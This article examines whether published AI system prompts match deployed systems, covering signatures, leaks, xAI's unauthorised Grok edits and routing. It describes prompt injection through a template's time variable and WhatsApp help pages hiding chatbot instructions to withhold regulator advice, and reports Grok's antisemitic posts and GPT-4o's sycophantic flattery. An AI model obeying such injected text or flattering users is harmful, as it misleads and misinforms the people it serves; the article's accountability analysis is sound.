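# Do published system prompts show how a deployed AI model behaves?

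## What is a system prompt, and what would verifying one mean?

A system prompt is the set of instructions that an AI company places before the user's messages in every conversation with its chatbot. Users normally do not see it. It gives the language model behind the chatbot a name, today's date, a tone, a list of tools and some rules about what to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says the prompts in its web and mobile apps supply current information such as the date and encourage habits such as a standard format for code. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 leaked, reconstructed or officially published prompts and call this text the main control that product teams have over a model inside an application.

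Some companies publish their system prompts, but a reader can't tell from the published text alone whether the company's servers use it or whether the model behaves as the prompt suggests. Both questions are easier to address after looking at what happens to a single message.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user opens the Claude app and types "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" The provider, meaning the company that runs the model and answers requests, uses software that builds a much longer text around the question and sends the whole text to the model.

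The software builds the system prompt from a template. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found one placeholder in the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, currentDateTime, a few lines from the end. The server replaces it with the real date and time when a conversation runs. A model has no clock, so without that line it could not work out which day "tomorrow" is.

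The prompt also includes tool descriptions. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a weather lookup, that the software can run at the model's request. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API), lists the parts of the prompt in order: a sentence announcing the tools, formatting instructions, a definition of each tool, the developer's own system prompt, and the tool configuration. Each definition explains in plain language what the tool does and when to use it. Anthropic calls the detail of these descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, so they steer the model as other instructions do.

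OpenAI's format has similar parts. IBM's *openai-harmony-0.0.8+ppc64le1 metadata and description*, a page for a software package that handles the format, includes a sample that starts with the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff date, the current date and a reasoning level set to "high". The developer's instruction (to answer in riddles) and the list of tools follow.

The user's message and any earlier turns are added last. The resulting rendered prompt is everything the model receives in one request, with every variable, tool description and retrieved passage filled in. It can be far longer than the published template. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5, at 2,677 words, with a leaked version of 17,501 words. The leaked file contained 88% of the published text's five-word sequences verbatim. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that the leak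 is accurate or complete. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions. The model described rules for using it and attributed them to unpublished blocks on tools, memory and web search that follow the core prompt. This answer is consistent with the leak, but it is only supporting evidence because a model can invent an account of its own instructions.

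Developers who write their own system prompts may not see the whole prompt either. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent "current date" to OpenAI's GPT-5 through the API and got the right date back. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, which suggests that his instructions were added to hidden text rather than replacing it.

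The server then splits the rendered prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. This produces a probability for each possible next token. The server picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same prompt can produce different replies on two runs. For the Lisbon question, the first output will probably be a request for the weather tool. The software runs the tool, adds the forecast to the text, and calls the model again. One question can therefore involve several rendered prompts, and the later ones contain material that the provider did not write.

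The configuration is everything besides the weights and the prompt that affects a reply, including routing, filters, tools, numerical precision and sampling settings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give examples of routing. In 2025 the company's router sent parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. In March 2026 a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, became the fallback for paying users who had reached their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

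A filter is separate software, often a second, smaller model, that checks a user's message or the model's reply and may change or block it. Because a filter can act after the model has written its reply, a user who sees a refusal cannot tell whether it came from an instruction in the prompt, the model's weights, or a filter.

### Documents that shape the weights

Some companies also publish documents that readers easily confuse with system prompts. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model specification" for a document that describes how a developer intends its models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

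These documents work mainly through training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company uses its constitution at various stages of training, and Claude itself uses the text to produce training material: conversations where the constitution might matter, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Any effect this has is stored in the model's weights. A system prompt is text sent with each request and leaves the weights unchanged, and the provider can edit it and see different replies within hours. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in what it labelled a system prompt update, without changing the model's name.

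A specification is also a weaker statement about how current models behave. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of its current models. The company gives several reasons why its production models fall short of the Spec: training may lag behind the latest text, may accidentally teach the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

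Someone could in principle verify a published system prompt by comparing it with the live one, which is stored as text on a server. A constitution can't be checked this way because its influence is spread across billions of numbers in the model, and nobody can recover the document from them to confirm that the company trained on the version it published.

The two kinds of document overlap in one place, where the Model Spec makes a promise about system prompts. OpenAI commits never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. An outsider who cannot see those prompts has no direct way to check this.

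### Hashes and signatures

Comparing two texts is the easy part of verification. The standard tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The example below shows a one-line prompt before and after one word is changed, with shortened, made-up hashes.

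| Prompt | Hash |
|---|---|
| Always tell the user when you are unsure. | 9f2c61…d07a |
| Never tell the user when you are unsure. | 41be08…7c35 |

The sentences share seven of their eight words, but their hashes look unrelated. Someone who recorded the first hash on Monday could tell on Friday that the prompt had changed, even without a copy of the original. They could not tell how much it had changed, because correcting a comma alters the hash as completely as reversing a rule.

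A hash doesn't show who wrote the file, so a provider can add a digital signature. The provider keeps one number secret, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software hashes the prompt and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and the check fails if a single word changes. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies signing to manifests, the files that describe tools to a model, and adds a check that each manifest is fresh. This second check is needed because an old signature stays mathematically valid, so a provider could keep displaying the prompt it signed in March long after replacing it on the server.

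A signed prompt on a website shows that the company vouches for the text, but not that any model received it. To verify that, an outsider would need a trustworthy hash of what the server loaded. If the provider simply reports that hash, the outsider must still take the provider's word.

### Two claims that come apart

A company that publishes a system prompt invites readers to believe two claims. The identity claim is that the company is running the weights, configuration and prompt it disclosed. The behaviour claim is that the deployed system behaves as the disclosure leads readers to expect.

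The identity claim can be true while the behaviour claim is false. In its prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude not to reproduce song lyrics. Even with perfect proof that the server loads this prompt word for word, along with the disclosed weights and configuration, a user might still find a phrasing that gets the model to recite a chorus. An instruction in a prompt is an input to the weights and does not guarantee what the model will do the way a line of ordinary program code would.

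An identity claim can also be false because of a trivial difference. If an engineer fixes a spelling mistake in the live prompt and forgets to update the website, the hashes no longer match and the claim is strictly false, but no user would notice a difference. The same could be true if a provider switched to a compressed copy of the weights whose replies were just as good.

A system's identity matters even to someone interested only in its behaviour, because nearly all evidence about behaviour comes from tests, and a test examines one system on one day. Its results apply to what users get next month only if the system is still the same, or if somebody has shown that the changes make no difference. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and standard API access were generally not enough to verify that the model evaluated was the model in service,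 which it calls "transparency without verifiability".

### How a mismatch arises

The simplest cause is a mistake. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which control how long the model reasons before it answers, and unintentionally lowered a third, called Extended. It restored that setting on 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who had chosen extended thinking got less of it than before. A setting like this can change without any change to the published prompt template. A provider wants to find such errors, so even its own checks are useful.

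An insider acting alone is harder to catch. An employee with access to the live prompt can change it without the company's approval, and may also be able to switch off an alarm or edit a record. The company itself is still honest in this case and will probably cooperate once it notices the change. Useful safeguards are those no single employee can bypass, such as a second person's approval or a record held elsewhere.

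A provider may also intend to deceive. It controls the servers, the website and the signing key, so it can publish one prompt and run another, sign a false statement, or recognise an inspector's account and give it the disclosed system while everyone else gets something different. Assurance here means justified confidence based on evidence that someone other than the provider can check. Most companies may never do any of this, but assurance has to be judged against the possibility, because a reader who is content to rule it out already trusts the provider and needs much less proof.

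From the outside the causes can look identical. Three test cases give the methods in later sections something definite to catch:

- Case A: an insider edits the live prompt while the published one stays as it was. The edit to the live prompt of Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, in May 2025 came close to this, but there was no published prompt to compare it with: according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI published its prompts only after that incident.
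- Case B: the published template stays the same and still matches the live one, but the text that the server inserts at run time changes.
- Case C: the provider serves different weights under the same model name.

Case B matters even when the inserted text is as minor as a date. In February 2026, a developer described a problem with an inserted date in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer's test had to be frozen in time, so they told several models to behave as though the date were 6 February. One of them, GPT-5 mini, answered 12 February. A rewritten tool description or a new block of rules can affect a test much more than a date can.

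Case C also happens in ordinary maintenance. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot (one fixed version) of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The product was called o4-mini both before and after the change.

The cases differ in which fingerprint would reveal them. The table assumes that someone can compute all four hashes honestly and the user sends the same message each time.

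| | Published prompt | Live template | Rendered prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | same | changes | changes | same |
| Case B | same | same | changes | same |
| Case C | same | same | same | changes |

The first column stays the same in every case, and it is the only one that a reader of the company's website can compute. In the third column, a rendered prompt that contains the time of day gets a new hash with every request, so a checker also needs to know which insertions the provider has disclosed.

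## Which companies publish system prompts, and have the texts matched what was running?

Most large AI companies keep their chatbots' system prompts private. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies on safety, reviewed eight of them and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed nothing for their leading systems. Anthropic omits parts of its prompts from the published versions, and xAI once blamed a scandal on instructions that were not in its published files.

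### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic published one full prompt in March 2024, when it released Claude 3, according to the Future of Life Institute. It began publishing prompts regularly that August, starting with those for three models (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). Alex Albert, the company's head of developer relations, promised that it would "log changes we make to the default system prompts" on Claude's website and in its mobile apps, VentureBeat reported. The promise did not cover the API, where Claude runs without these prompts.

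Anthropic is still publishing system prompts more than two years later. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page in its developer documentation, contains a prompt dated 9 November 2026.

Anthropic publishes only some of its system prompts. The company now explains on its index page, *System prompts*, that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions. An earlier wording of the page lacked this explanation, and readers could easily have taken the published text for the prompt in every chat. Anthropic also publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work, as Willison pointed out in September 2026.

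The Opus 5 prompt gives some idea of what else reaches the model. Anthropic names six reminders that it may add to a conversation when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) detects something or another condition applies. It explains the purpose of one, which helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, but does not give the wording of any. Anthropic also covers cases where a user has selected a Fable model and a safety mechanism redirects the question to Opus 5, which it estimates happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Few other companies' users have this kind of information about added text and model switching.

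### What xAI and the others disclose

xAI, the maker of Grok, has kept Grok prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing files and their history of changes, since May 2025. The company is now called SpaceXSI, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), but it used the name xAI during most of the events below. By that November, the Future of Life Institute listed the published material as including prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and two Grok features on the social network X, as well as text that xAI inserts ahead of developers' own instructions in its API. Disclosing the API text was unusual. OpenAI, for example, had left developers to discover for themselves that GPT-5 received a hidden date.

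In May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub projects, listed the last change to xAI's repository as six months earlier. xAI had revised Grok's instructions repeatedly in a single week of July 2025, so it is more likely that the company stopped updating the files than that it stopped editing the prompts. This may be why Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing its chat prompts.

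Several companies are more open about their coding tools. OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, and the GPT-5.5 version includes a rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. The French company Mistral released the prompts for its Vibe tool in December 2025. In July 2026, xAI released all the code for Grok Build, including its prompts, a day after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers to the company's storage. In *13 posts tagged “xai”*, Willison presumed that xAI was trying to regain users' trust.

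A coding tool of this kind runs on the user's computer, so its maker gives up little by publishing a prompt that the program already contains. A user can also read the code to see what the program sends. But the provider's server can add text after the request arrives, so the published prompt may still be incomplete.

Some companies that don't publish their chatbots' system prompts do publish their models' weights. Anyone can download models from Meta, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and whoever runs a downloaded copy chooses its system prompt. These companies also run their own chatbots, and the weights don't reveal the system prompts used there. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that none of the three disclosed those prompts.

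| Company | Published prompt for its chatbot | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for each current model | November 2026 |
| xAI | Files on GitHub, unchanged for about six months | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google | None | April 2026 |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None | November 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute's indicator records which system prompts each company shares and how many versions. In November 2025, it listed Anthropic as sharing three versions each for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and one each for three newer models. The institute did not test whether any of these prompts was running, so a company could do well on the indicator by publishing a prompt it had stopped using.

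Broader transparency rankings are a poor guide to whether a company publishes its system prompts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data and energy use to usage policies. The average score was about 40. IBM came first with 95, and xAI tied for last with the image company Midjourney, at 14. Yet xAI was then one of only two companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison that published chatbot prompts.

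### Two unauthorised edits at xAI

In the first known incident, before xAI had published any system prompts, an edit to Grok's live prompt caused the chatbot to censor answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. The Future of Life Institute dates this to February 2024, but the Fortune article it cites is from 24 February 2025, and the later year is correct. After the edit drew public attention, xAI quickly reversed it and blamed an unnamed employee for acting without authorisation.

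Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves a since-deleted post by Igor Babuschkin of xAI about such an edit. Babuschkin wrote that an employee had pushed a change they thought would help "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do. Users could therefore ask Grok for its instructions and had some chance of spotting a bad edit. His explanation also implies that one person could change Grok's instructions without anyone else's approval.

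xAI had evidently not closed that gap by May 2025, when Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. This time nobody needed to see a prompt to know that something was wrong, because the replies were so plainly out of place. Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. xAI apologised, undid the change and again attributed it to an employee's unauthorised edit. It then published Grok's prompts and said that it would keep doing so on GitHub, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

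Both incidents resemble Case A, the insider's edit. Only xAI has said who made the edits, and an outsider cannot tell a rogue employee from a manager who approved a change and later regretted it. Publishing the prompt would not have prevented either edit, and the file on GitHub would probably have stayed the same. At most, a reader could have noticed that nothing in the published text explained Grok's behaviour and suspected that a different prompt was running.

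### The tool descriptions missing from Claude's prompt

Later in May 2025, Willison read the prompts Anthropic had published for its new Claude 4 models and found that they lacked the descriptions of the tools available to the model. The omission mattered because Anthropic itself considers these descriptions important.

Willison checked again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the tool descriptions were still missing from the published prompt. Claude listed its tools for him, including functions for running commands, searching past conversations, looking up places and fetching sports results. He argued that this material may be more useful than the published prompt to anyone who wants to get the most out of the app.

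Anthropic has not filled this gap, but it now warns on its index page that other versions of the prompt exist, which makes the disclosure more accurate. Willison had not found the company running a sentence that contradicted the published one. Even if every published word was live, the model would also have received thousands of words missing from the site. Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on what the company says it is publishing. It would be false to call the Claude 4 text "the system prompt", but "one version of the core prompt" could be accurate.

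### The Grok posts of July 2025

The clearest mismatch on record came two months after xAI's promise. In the second week of July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic tropes on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Users noticed at once. On 10 July Willison looked for a cause in the published prompt, and his best guess was a pair of instructions. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

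By 12 July xAI had published its own explanation, in which it blamed different text, quoting a line that told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison had based his own sensible diagnosis on the prompts xAI published on GitHub, but he found that this line did not appear anywhere in their history.

This evidence is unusually strong because xAI supplied both the published files and the explanation that contradicted them, so it doesn't depend on a leak or on a chatbot's account of itself. Willison called the company's manual process for updating the repository clearly inadequate and urged it to publish new prompts there automatically whenever they went live. That would help if the files had fallen behind, but not if the offending lines came from another part of the system that the repository had never covered.

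The developer Ian Bicking argued, in a comment that Willison quoted and called astute, that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into racism or Nazism. If he is right, the deeper cause lay in Grok's weights or safety training. xAI's explanation would be incomplete even if it quoted the live prompt correctly, and outsiders could not check which part of the system was responsible.

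A few days later xAI used the repository as it had promised, after finding two problems in the newly released Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model had no answer, so it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. Willison and others had already noticed searches for Musk's posts on X.

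xAI changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub, where Willison could read the new wording. One added line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. As evidence of what xAI intended, this was useful and quick. It did not show that the servers had loaded the new files. And in the surname case the damaging words had come from a web search, so they entered the rendered prompt as retrieved text and could never have appeared in the published template.

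### Why leaked prompts are weak evidence

For most companies' chatbots, leaks are the only system prompt texts outsiders have. Leaks are also the usual source for the parts of its prompts that Anthropic doesn't publish. A leaked text can be accurate, but it can also differ from the live prompt for several reasons.

The first problem is that a model can make up its own instructions. Asking repeatedly helps to some extent. In July 2025 Willison tried to extract the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI had described but not published. He tried several approaches, got the same result each time and concluded that it was probably real. This is reasonable, since separate inventions would be unlikely to agree word for word. But the results would also agree if the model were reciting an old text it had learned in training or found on the web.

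It is easy to wrongly suspect a company of hiding a system prompt, as happened with Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok available on a $300-a-month plan. In July 2025 an anonymous user asked the model to show its system prompt, and it replied that it was unable to. When asked whether its instructions forbade this, it answered yes. Willison reported the exchange as a sign that xAI had taken measures to hide the prompt, contrary to Babuschkin's stated policy.

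Willison soon added two corrections. The refusal might have been a display fault, because Grok's prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the website failed to show properly. A screenshot that seemed to reveal the hidden text supported this explanation. But Grok 4 Heavy could also have searched the web and found the prompt for the ordinary Grok 4, in which case the screenshot showed a different model's instructions. He concluded that it was impossible to tell for sure. The model's "yes" was weak evidence anyway, because the question had suggested the explanation.

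Even an accurate copy of a system prompt may be out of date. Anthropic published three versions of the prompt for Claude Opus 4 within about six months of the model's release. Anyone who compared a prompt leaked in the first month with the page in the sixth would have found differences and could have mistaken an ordinary update for deception.

A prompt may also be specific to one user. In December 2024 Willison described how Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Perfect copies from two users would therefore have differed. In Claude, turning web search on or off changes the prompt.

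Comparing a leaked prompt with a published one can mislead when they come from different products. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (November 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported a leak of 953,659 characters, compared it with the 31,881 characters that Anthropic had published for Claude Fable 5.2, and concluded that the company had disclosed less than 3.4% of the prompt. But the leak reportedly came from Claude Code, and Anthropic's published prompts cover only the chat apps. About 330,000 of the leaked characters described 128 tools. If the leak is real, it gives a good idea of how much text a coding agent needs, but the 3.4% figure does not measure how much of the chat prompt Anthropic withholds.

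Overlap with an official text supports the shared passages of a leaked prompt but is only weak evidence that the rest is genuine. Patsakis and colleagues found most of Anthropic's published Fable 5 prompt inside a much longer leaked version. Such overlap is expected in a genuine leak, but a forger would also start from the published text, because it is easy to copy and makes the rest look authentic.

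The best leaks are supported by evidence beyond the model's original recitation of its prompt. Developer Tommy Hughes obtained what looked like GPT-5's hidden API prompt, which set the level of detail in its answers to 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text, but he found similar wording in earlier ChatGPT leaks. When he asked GPT-5 about the setting without suggesting a number, it answered about 3 out of 10. He judged the leak accurate but still asked OpenAI for official documentation so that developers would know exactly what the model received.

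When a company's own website leaks a prompt, there is no risk that the text was invented. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's site was exposing the instructions for its characters, including a "crazy conspiracist". The Future of Life Institute's later list of xAI's prompts on GitHub did not mention any for these characters. This is good evidence that xAI had written such instructions and left them out of its main public record.

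### The case for publishing anyway

Almost every mismatch described above involves Anthropic or xAI, but this does not show that they are less honest about their prompts than OpenAI or Google. Outsiders can find a gap between the published and live prompts only if the company publishes one. Willison could show that xAI's explanation of July 2025 did not match its prompt history because xAI had made that history public.

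Publication also lets outsiders follow changes over time. Willison keeps a collection of Anthropic's published prompts, which a program checks daily, and readers can compare each version with the last. This is how he noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt had gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. His summary also lists rules that had been removed, including one against thanking users for reaching out. Companies have little reason to announce that they have dropped a safeguard, so a full text is more informative about removals than a press release.

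The collection offers some protection against quiet revision too. If Anthropic rewrote an old entry on its website, the entry would no longer match Willison's saved copy. This protection is limited because he reconstructed the earlier history from the dates Anthropic gave. It also depends on one volunteer, a weakness that the tamper-evident logs discussed later are meant to remove.

The strongest argument for publishing a system prompt is that it commits the company to a precise claim, which an employee, a court or a regulator with access to the servers could show to be false. If a company says only that its chatbot is "designed with safety in mind", an investigator has nothing specific to disprove.

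Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, is suing xAI in London over fake sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. Her lawyers rely on Grok's system prompt, under which they say the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). They also cite an instruction in xAI's favour, reported by GDN Online, not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes. AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI says chatbot added own fake abusive* describes the instructions in the claim as publicly posted.

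In a defence dated 29 October 2026, the company denied liability, arguing among other things that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", Claims Journal reported. The court has yet to decide the case. If the quoted instructions are the ones xAI put on GitHub, it would be awkward for the company to deny using them, because it would have to say that its own publication was wrong. But Asato objected to the images on 12 January 2026, and the files on GitHub had last changed several weeks before that. To link the published instructions to the images, her lawyers may have to show that Grok was still running them in January. The records that would settle this are on the company's servers.

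## If the published prompt is genuine, how much does it say about behaviour?

If the server records in a case like Asato's showed that the published instructions were running word for word, the court would know one of the inputs to the model. The chatbot's reply to a given message would still depend on the text the server added, the weights, the configuration, and how closely the model followed its instructions. AI companies have had trouble with each of these in production, and sometimes did not foresee the results even though they had the full prompt.

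### Text that arrives after publication

The variables that a server fills in can carry instructions. Recombine tested this with the template that xAI had published for Grok, which has a variable meant to hold the time. When Recombine filled that variable with instructions designed to produce a false answer, the model gave the false answer in every run, although the template looked unchanged.

This works because nothing reliably indicates to the model that only a time should follow "the current time is". It is a hostile version of Case B. A server could block it by rejecting any value that isn't a valid time, but an outsider can't see whether it does. The experiment is not evidence that xAI ever misused the variable, but it means that readers can't rule out hidden instructions unless a company discloses what each variable may contain as well as the template.

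Retrieved documents can also carry instructions. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, provided an example in October 2026. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that his data deletion company, Redact, found text in WhatsApp's help pages that did not appear on screen. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

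All but two of the blocks were harmless. One of the two was on the page about deleting an account. For people who can't use the normal procedure because they have lost their phone or number, the visible text said that WhatsApp would eventually remove the account, generally after 120 days without use, or 365 days in the United States. The hidden text repeated this and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It prohibited any reference to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". Yet WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe says that people may complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this right.

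WhatsApp told WIRED, which reported on the findings, that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That aim is reasonable and would explain much of the second block, but it doesn't explain the first well, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice.

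The notes are good evidence of what WhatsApp wanted. Saltman has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Internet Archive holds copies of the pages with the hidden text, and WhatsApp confirmed what the notes were for. It is less clear how they affected real conversations, since a chatbot may ignore an instruction or never retrieve the page that contains it. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the hidden text sat near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude". The name suggests that WhatsApp stored notes for the chatbot alongside the help articles and supplied them together.

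If so, Meta could have published the chatbot's full system prompt without revealing either rule. Outsiders learned of the rules only through a bug. By 18 October all 102 blocks had gone from the pages, but the chatbot may still have been receiving them.

### New behaviour from the same words

A chatbot can also change a great deal while its instructions stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The model kept the same name after the update, so this was Case C on a very large scale.

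OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update to training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score the replies, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

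OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which it said would "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Editing the prompt could therefore offset part of the effects of training within hours, but OpenAI still needed to replace the weights.

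Even if ChatGPT's system prompt had been public, it would have given readers no warning, because OpenAI made the first relevant edit two days after the behaviour changed. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Its Model Spec gave no warning either, since it explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

An outsider reading the prompt could hardly have predicted the sycophancy, because it surprised even OpenAI, which had the prompt, the weights and the training data. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process and launched anyway.

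That summer, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its replies worse, without any deliberate change to the prompt or the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's explanation.

| What went wrong | Models affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
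| Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors as the model generated tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip, mishandled the step that finds the most probable next tokens | Mainly Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks from late August |

The first fault initially misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it distributed work among its servers, and many more requests went to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a run of bad replies while others, with the same prompt and model name, noticed nothing.

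Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice it posted while investigating, said that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. This was accurate for most of the month but would have given readers little idea of the share affected in the worst hour. Anthropic also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Users could not check this themselves, though the faults Anthropic described plausibly explain the complaints.

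Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to its own account (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User reports helped the company find the faults.

Two further changes affected Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks before answering, from high to medium. This reduced long delays, and Anthropic explained the change to users in a message in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

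The other change was a bug that removed Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning so that Claude can see why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the bug cleared it on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Because the bug changed the rendered prompt by removing text, someone checking only for unauthorised additions would have missed it.

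### When another model answers

Routing makes behaviour harder to predict because the model that answers may not be the one the user chose. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could switch models when a ChatGPT conversation became sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system routed each message separately and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder reported that users had identified one of the substitutes as "gpt-5-chat-safety". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users could not turn the switching off at the time.

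A provider may have good reasons to route a distressed user to a model that handles such conversations better. But a reader who carefully studied how GPT-4o responded to its instructions would learn little about the model answering these messages, which are among those where behaviour matters most.

Anthropic uses routing mainly to limit misuse. When Claude Fable 5 was new, classifiers screened each message for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged messages instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in every independent evaluation it covers, Fable 5 refused some of the test questions or Opus 4.8 received them instead. A score published under Fable 5's name could therefore include another model's answers. Claude Code recorded each switch,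 but in a separate log entry that an evaluator could overlook.

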